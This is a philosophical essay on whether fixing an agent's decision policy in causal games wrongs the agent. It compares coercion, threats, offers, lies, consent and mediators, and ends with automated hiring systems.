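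In EffortVille, do(Temperament = hard-working) could mean relocating the firm to a town full of hard workers or giving the existing workers a drug that makes them industrious. The model represents both as the same intervention, and in both cases the workers go on choosing best responses, but the drug interferes with them far more. We therefore can't judge how much an intervention interferes with someone's mind just by checking whether it acts on their decision rule.

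### The moral argument

The claim that fixing a policy wrongs the agent needs an argument, which we can set out as follows:

1. Designers should change what agents do only by means that work through the agents' own reasoning.
2. Fixing an agent's policy replaces the agent's reasoning.
3. The other tools of mechanism design, such as taxes, rewards and control over information, work through that reasoning.
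4. So designers should use those tools instead of fixing policies.

Fixing an agent's policy doesn't always lower its payoff, so the objection can't rest on payoffs alone. If the council fixes the worker's policy at "never go", the worker gets 5, the same as in the no-university equilibria. Supporters of the objection would say that the worker has still lost something that the payoffs don't measure.

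### Whether a fixed policy replaces reasoning

Woodward, in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, assumes that every intervention cuts a variable off from its previous causes, as a hard intervention does. This is harmless for a barometer, whose reading an experimenter can set with a randomising device. But the previous causes of a psychological state include the person's reasons, so an intervention of this kind would cut the state off from those reasons.

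Campbell, in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, tries to extend this account of causation to the mind, in particular to explain how reasons can be causes. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, describes the problem Campbell sees. If interventions must be "surgical" in this way, intervening on a psychological state suspends the person's rational autonomy. Campbell concludes that the account needs amending before it can apply to psychology.

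Suppose we want to know whether Billy's intention to accept a job offer causes him to sign the contract. A surgical intervention would give him the intention regardless of what he thought of the salary or the work. None of his reasons would support it, and he might drop it as soon as he asked himself why he had it. We would then learn little from the experiment about people who form intentions for reasons.

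One possible reply is that we can intervene on minds without graph surgery. Eronen, in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, gives the example of memory experiments in which participants watch a video of a pickpocket in a black hat, later receive information that the hat was red, and then report that it was red. The researchers have changed a belief, which has changed what the participants say. But they have not suspended the participants' reasoning, since the participants can treat the false information as evidence about the hat.

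Eronen, in *Interventionism and the Challenge of Psychological Causation*, argues that psychological interventions are likely to be soft and "fat-handed", meaning they affect other variables besides the intended one. For example, the false information about the hat might also make people less confident in their memory of the pickpocket's face. Eronen thinks researchers currently have no conceptual tools for drawing causal conclusions from such interventions.

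Soft interventions might still help defend the idea that reasons are causes, but they don't help defend fixing a policy, because a hard intervention on a decision rule, by definition, cuts the rule off from its usual causes.

However, a policy can be fixed without changing how the agent reasons, because a decision rule in a causal game describes only how an agent behaves. If the council closes the university, workers can still form opinions about whether to study, but those opinions no longer affect whether they do.

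*Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (Buckareff, 2025) discusses a case from Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist works out your intentions from the state of your brain and decides, on one occasion, to produce exactly the nerve signals needed to carry them out. Your body does just what you intended. John Bishop argues that how your body moves is still wholly up to the neurophysiologist, even if the neurophysiologist has a general policy of matching your intentions.

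The case matters because, on a standard view, an intentional action has to be caused by the person's mental states *in the right way*. Donald Davidson's example of a climber shows why "in the right way" is necessary. The climber wants to rid himself of the weight of another man on his rope, and knows he could do so by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it. His desire has caused the movement that would satisfy it, but he hasn't dropped the man intentionally.

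Buckareff argues that a causal route through another agent's control is also the wrong sort for intentional action, so a person under direct manipulation isn't acting intentionally. Brand thinks any route through a second agent's intentional actions rules out agency, while Bishop thinks only some do.

If the council fixes a worker's policy at the rule the worker would have chosen, the worker is in a similar position to Peacocke's subject. The worker's behaviour matches their intentions, but only because the council picked a matching rule. If the worker changed their mind, their behaviour would stay the same unless the council changed the rule.

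According to the review *Causation in Psychology by John Campbell (Harvard University Press, 2020)* (2023), Campbell's later book argues that our idea of causation includes causal processes, such as the train of thought that leads Billy to accept the job, and that facts about interventions don't fully capture these processes. If somebody fixes Billy's policy at accepting, he may still go through the same train of thought, but it no longer leads him to accept.

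So the premise seems right when one person controls another's behaviour, even if the imposed rule suits the person being controlled. It applies less clearly when an outsider restricts a policy without fixing all of it. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, discuss an imaginary computer called the God Machine, which predicts people's decisions and prevents any decision to do something morally atrocious. They reply to John Harris, who objects that the machine undercuts freedom.

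In a causal game, we could represent a person under the God Machine as choosing the best rule that contains no atrocities. Their payoffs and circumstances would still influence which rule they chose. If they would never choose an atrocity anyway, the machine would never have to act, whereas Peacocke's neurophysiologist produces even harmless movements. The machine may still reduce everyone's freedom, but it doesn't replace the reasoning of people who would never choose an atrocity.

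### Overriding the worker instead of the firm

Mishra and colleagues' own example counts against the premise that the other tools of mechanism design work through agents' reasoning. Their alternative to fixing the firm's rule is to force the worker to attend university, which leaves the firm free to choose but takes away the worker's choice. By the adaptation test described earlier, the worker is no longer an agent at that decision.

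The complaint may be stronger here, because the firm's decision belongs to an automated system, while the worker is a person who has to spend three years studying. The worker also gets less, 7/2 instead of the 5 they would get if the firm's rule were fixed at "hire everyone", while the firm does equally well either way.

Mishra and colleagues could reply that they were concerned only with the *target* agent, whose incentives the designer is trying to change. But if designers should work through agents' own reasoning, it isn't clear why that requirement should protect the firm and not the worker. Removing education from the application form avoids the problem, because both players then choose for themselves. Changing the payoffs also seems to avoid it.

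### Threats and offers

A threat, unlike physical compulsion, works through your reasoning. If somebody threatens to fine you for missing a lecture, you can compare the options and decide, whereas if they drag you there, you haven't chosen to attend. In the mechanised graph, a threat changes the agent's payoff function and leaves the arrows into its decision rule in place.

But a threat can lead to exactly the same outcome as compulsion. Suppose the council fines every worker who doesn't go to university 8. If the firm hires graduates with probability x and others with probability y, a lazy worker's expected gain from going is now

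5(x − y) − 2 + 8

Workers have the least reason to go when the firm hires everyone without a degree and nobody with one. Even then, a lazy worker gains 1 by going and a hard worker gains 2. Everyone therefore goes whatever the firm does, and nobody pays the fine, so the payoffs are the same as when the council announces compulsory attendance.

A threat, unlike compulsion, leaves people the option of refusing and accepting the penalty, which matters for people the council didn't have in mind. Suppose one worker has to look after a sick parent, which raises the cost of university to 10, and the firm would hire this worker with or without a degree. Under compulsory attendance, the worker gets 5 − 10 = −5. Under the fine, the worker stays at home, pays, and gets 5 − 8 = −3.

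Suppose the council instead pays workers 8 for going to university. Everyone behaves as they would under the fine, but the average worker gets 7/2 + 8 = 23/2, and the worker with the sick parent stays at home and gets 5 instead of −3.

People usually judge the fine and the payment very differently, even though both lead to the same behaviour. A common test for telling a threat from an offer is whether the proposal makes you worse or better off than you would have been without it. The arrows in the mechanised graph don't depend on this, so we can't use them to tell whether an intervention is coercive.

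Threats aren't always wrong, either. Most people accept fines for speeding but not a robber's demand for money, although both work by making one option worse. To explain the difference, we would have to consider who is making the threat, what it is for, and what the person is entitled to, and the model includes none of these.

### Choices that someone else has determined

If a fine leaves most workers with only one rational choice, one might doubt that it differs much from fixing their policy. An argument by Derk Pereboom, which Buckareff's paper sets out to answer, could support this doubt. Pereboom is interested in free will and moral responsibility, and describes four versions of a man called Plum who decides to murder Ms White:

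1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum starts to deliberate. This makes him reason more selfishly and guarantees that he will decide to kill her.
2. Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene directly.
3. Plum's home and community trained him to reason that way.
4. Plum is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything that happens.

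Pereboom claims that Plum isn't responsible in the first case, and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible in the last. In all four cases, factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. Someone could similarly argue that a large fine is no better than a fixed policy, because in both cases something beyond the worker's control determines what the worker does.

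Buckareff replies that direct manipulation is different from ordinary causes. When the neuroscientists intervene in Plum's brain to guarantee a decision, the decision isn't Plum's intentional action. Ordinary causes don't have this effect, because no second agent controls the process. Buckareff doesn't discuss fines, but the same reasoning would distinguish them from direct manipulation. The council changes the worker's circumstances, and the worker then decides through their own deliberation.

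The button example shows why it is hard to draw this distinction using a causal game. We would naturally represent the button as changing what Plum wants, after which he chooses a best response. If White had hired a bodyguard, a selfish Plum might have decided to leave her alone, so his decision rule still responds to his circumstances. Yet Buckareff denies that he is acting intentionally. The drug that makes workers industrious raises the same problem, because it influences people without fixing their policies.

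Bublitz and Merkel call an intervention *indirect* if it reaches a person through the senses, as conversation does, and *direct* if it reaches the brain by another route. *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology* discusses this distinction, which would separate the button and the drug from the fine. People who think the distinction matters morally usually argue that we have more control over influences we consciously perceive, because we can think about them. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* (2024) asks why we may influence someone by rational argument but not by drugging them, and proposes that people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons.

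### Promises that nobody means to keep

Lies also reach people through the senses. One example is the sadistic designer's false promise to Alice that both prisoners will go free if they cooperate. Alice thinks about the offer and chooses a best response to the game she believes she is playing. If she cooperates half the time while Bob defects, her expected payoff is

1/2 × (−5) + 1/2 × (−2) = −3.5

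Alice would have got −2 without the lie. Bob gets −1 instead of −2, so the harm to her is greater than the fall of 1/2 in the prisoners' total payoff.

The designer could have produced the same payoffs by fixing Alice's policy at cooperating with probability 1/2. By lying, the designer leaves her reasoning intact but uses it against her, and it's hard to see why she should prefer that to having her policy fixed. If the designer had openly fixed her policy, she would at least know what had happened.

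The principle that designers should work through agents' own reasoning is therefore too weak, because it permits the lie. We could strengthen it by also requiring that an intervention would still work if the agent knew all about it:

| Intervention | Does the agent it acts on still choose? | Would it still work if that agent knew all about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory attendance | No | Yes |
| Fine of 8 for staying away | Yes | Yes |
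| Payment of 8 for attending | Yes | Yes |
| Removing the degree from the form | Yes | Yes |
| False promise to Alice | Yes | No |

The stronger principle rules out both compulsory attendance and the false promise, but it permits robbery, since a robber's threat works even when the victim knows about it. Anyone who makes the moral argument therefore also needs to explain which threats are acceptable.

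### When agents set their own policies

The outsider has made all the interventions so far, but do(Π = π) doesn't specify who sets the policy. Woodward thinks that many voluntary human actions meet the conditions for an intervention, and that people tend to treat their own actions as interventions by default.

Whether a choice is free and whether it is an intervention are separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of an experimenter who looks at the air pressure and freely chooses to set a barometer to match. That choice isn't an intervention in the required sense, because the reading still depends on the air pressure. Conversely, a natural process can be an intervention without any human involvement. We therefore can't infer from the do-operator alone that anyone has lost their freedom.

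Agents can even use hard interventions to make their own choices. In MacDermott and colleagues' account of functional decision theory, you decide what to do about Newcomb's boxes by comparing what would happen if you fixed your own rule at taking one box or at taking both. We can describe an ordinary best response in a similar way. If the firm's rule is π₂, the worker's best response is whichever rule π gives the highest value of

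E[U₁ | do(Π₁ = π, Π₂ = π₂)]

where U₁ is the worker's payoff. The worker considers what would happen under each rule and picks the best.

The worker's circumstances and preferences still determine which rule comes out best in this comparison, so the arrows into Π₁ remain until the worker has chosen. When the council fixes the policy, it may also compare rules, but it does so according to its own aims. The moral complaint is that the council has made a comparison that the worker should have made.

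This objection doesn't apply to commitment. Mishra and colleagues use the same notation for a leader who commits to a policy as for a regulator who imposes one. The leader chose the commitment, so nobody has bypassed the leader's choice, although the leader may later wish it weren't binding.

### Consent

Agents can also agree to let somebody else fix their policies. In *Is consent to psychological interventions less important than consent to bodily interventions?*, Forsberg, Douglas and Savulescu (2025) start from the standard view that doctors need valid consent to treat a patient who is able to decide. They note that people discuss this requirement much less often for psychological interventions.

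A surgeon who performs the operation a patient agreed to respects the patient's choice, even though the patient makes no choices under anaesthetic. The moral argument should therefore apply only to fixing an agent's policy without its consent.

Consent often has to come early, because the agent will later want to do something else. Suppose the traffic authority holds a daily lottery to decide which drivers must take the long road. The lottery shortens every driver's average journey, so they all have reason to agree to it. But on any given day, the drivers assigned to the long road would get home sooner by ignoring the assignment. If drivers can withdraw their consent every morning, the scheme fails; otherwise, the authority has to override what they want that day based on what they agreed to earlier.

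An arrangement can also be unfair to others even if the agent consents to it. The firm in the hiring game would gladly commit to a rule that sorts workers by temperament, but some of its gain would come from the workers, who haven't agreed to the rule.

Monderer and Tennenholtz, who worked out the cost of promised payments, have also studied *mediators*. A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who hands over their decision, but can't force anyone to do so. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma again, without the false promise, and suppose a mediator announces the following policy. If both prisoners hand over their decisions, it will cooperate for both of them. If only one does, it will defect for that prisoner. Alice's payoffs are then:

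| | Bob hands over his decision | Bob cooperates himself | Bob defects himself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice hands over her decision | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Alice cooperates herself | −5 | −1 | −5 |
| Alice defects herself | −2 | 0 | −2 |

Handing over her decision is never worse for Alice than the alternatives, and is better than defecting if Bob hands over his decision too. The same is true for Bob. If neither plays a dominated strategy, they both use the mediator and serve one year each instead of two. Securing this outcome with promised payments would cost 2, but the mediator doesn't have to pay anyone. (Both prisoners defecting without the mediator is still a Nash equilibrium, because handing over a decision makes no difference unless the other prisoner does the same.)

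The mediator decides what each prisoner does, but only because the prisoners have chosen to let it. As with the drivers, they mustn't be able to change their minds at the last moment. If Alice could take back her decision just before the mediator cooperated for both of them, she would gain 1 by defecting.

### Interventions that nobody carries out

Often, do(Π = π) is only part of a calculation. Woodward points out that a causal claim depends on what would happen if there were an intervention, whether or not anyone makes one. An economist who asks how firms would respond to a university lottery hasn't overridden anyone's choice, and neither has an analyst who fixes a firm's policy in Mishra and colleagues' algorithm to record what the firm has already decided.

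The objection matters when somebody proposes to impose the policy in real life. The calculation may then be misleading, because a hard intervention on the worker's rule leaves the worker's payoff function unchanged. If workers resent being forced to study, and this resentment lowers each worker's payoff by 2, their average payoff under compulsory attendance is 3/2 instead of 7/2. The calculation gives 3/2 only if the analyst also changes the payoff function.

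### When the decision-maker is software

An automated system makes the firm's decisions in the hiring game, so it isn't obvious whose choice a regulator would bypass by fixing the system's rule.

The objection probably does not apply to the program itself, which only checks whether an applicant has a degree and applies a rule. Campbell argues that only humans have the kind of mental process that explains the sense in which we are free. If he is right, the program has no such process for an intervention to bypass.

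The firm's managers have a better claim. Buckareff argues that a device can implement its designer's intentions by proxy, so a person whose behaviour it controls is in the same position as if the designer had intervened personally. Similarly, we could say the hiring system makes the managers' decisions for them. If a regulator reprograms it, the managers can no longer hire as they intended, but they can still think for themselves, argue against the rule, or stop recruiting. Their situation is more like having to follow a building code than having a neurophysiologist control their movements.

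If the managers fix the system's rule themselves, the choice is theirs. The program may be the same as if the system had changed the rule itself, and do(Π₂ = π) doesn't specify who made the change.

Responsibility for the results also depends on who set the rule. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* discusses theories, such as one by Deery and Nahmias, that use interventions to identify the source of an action. Roughly, they ask how the outcome would change if we altered a possible cause or the background conditions. Suppose the regulator has fixed the hiring rule at "reject everyone". Changing the firm's payoffs would make no difference to the applicants, but changing the regulator's decision could get them jobs. Rejected applicants should therefore direct any complaint to the regulator.
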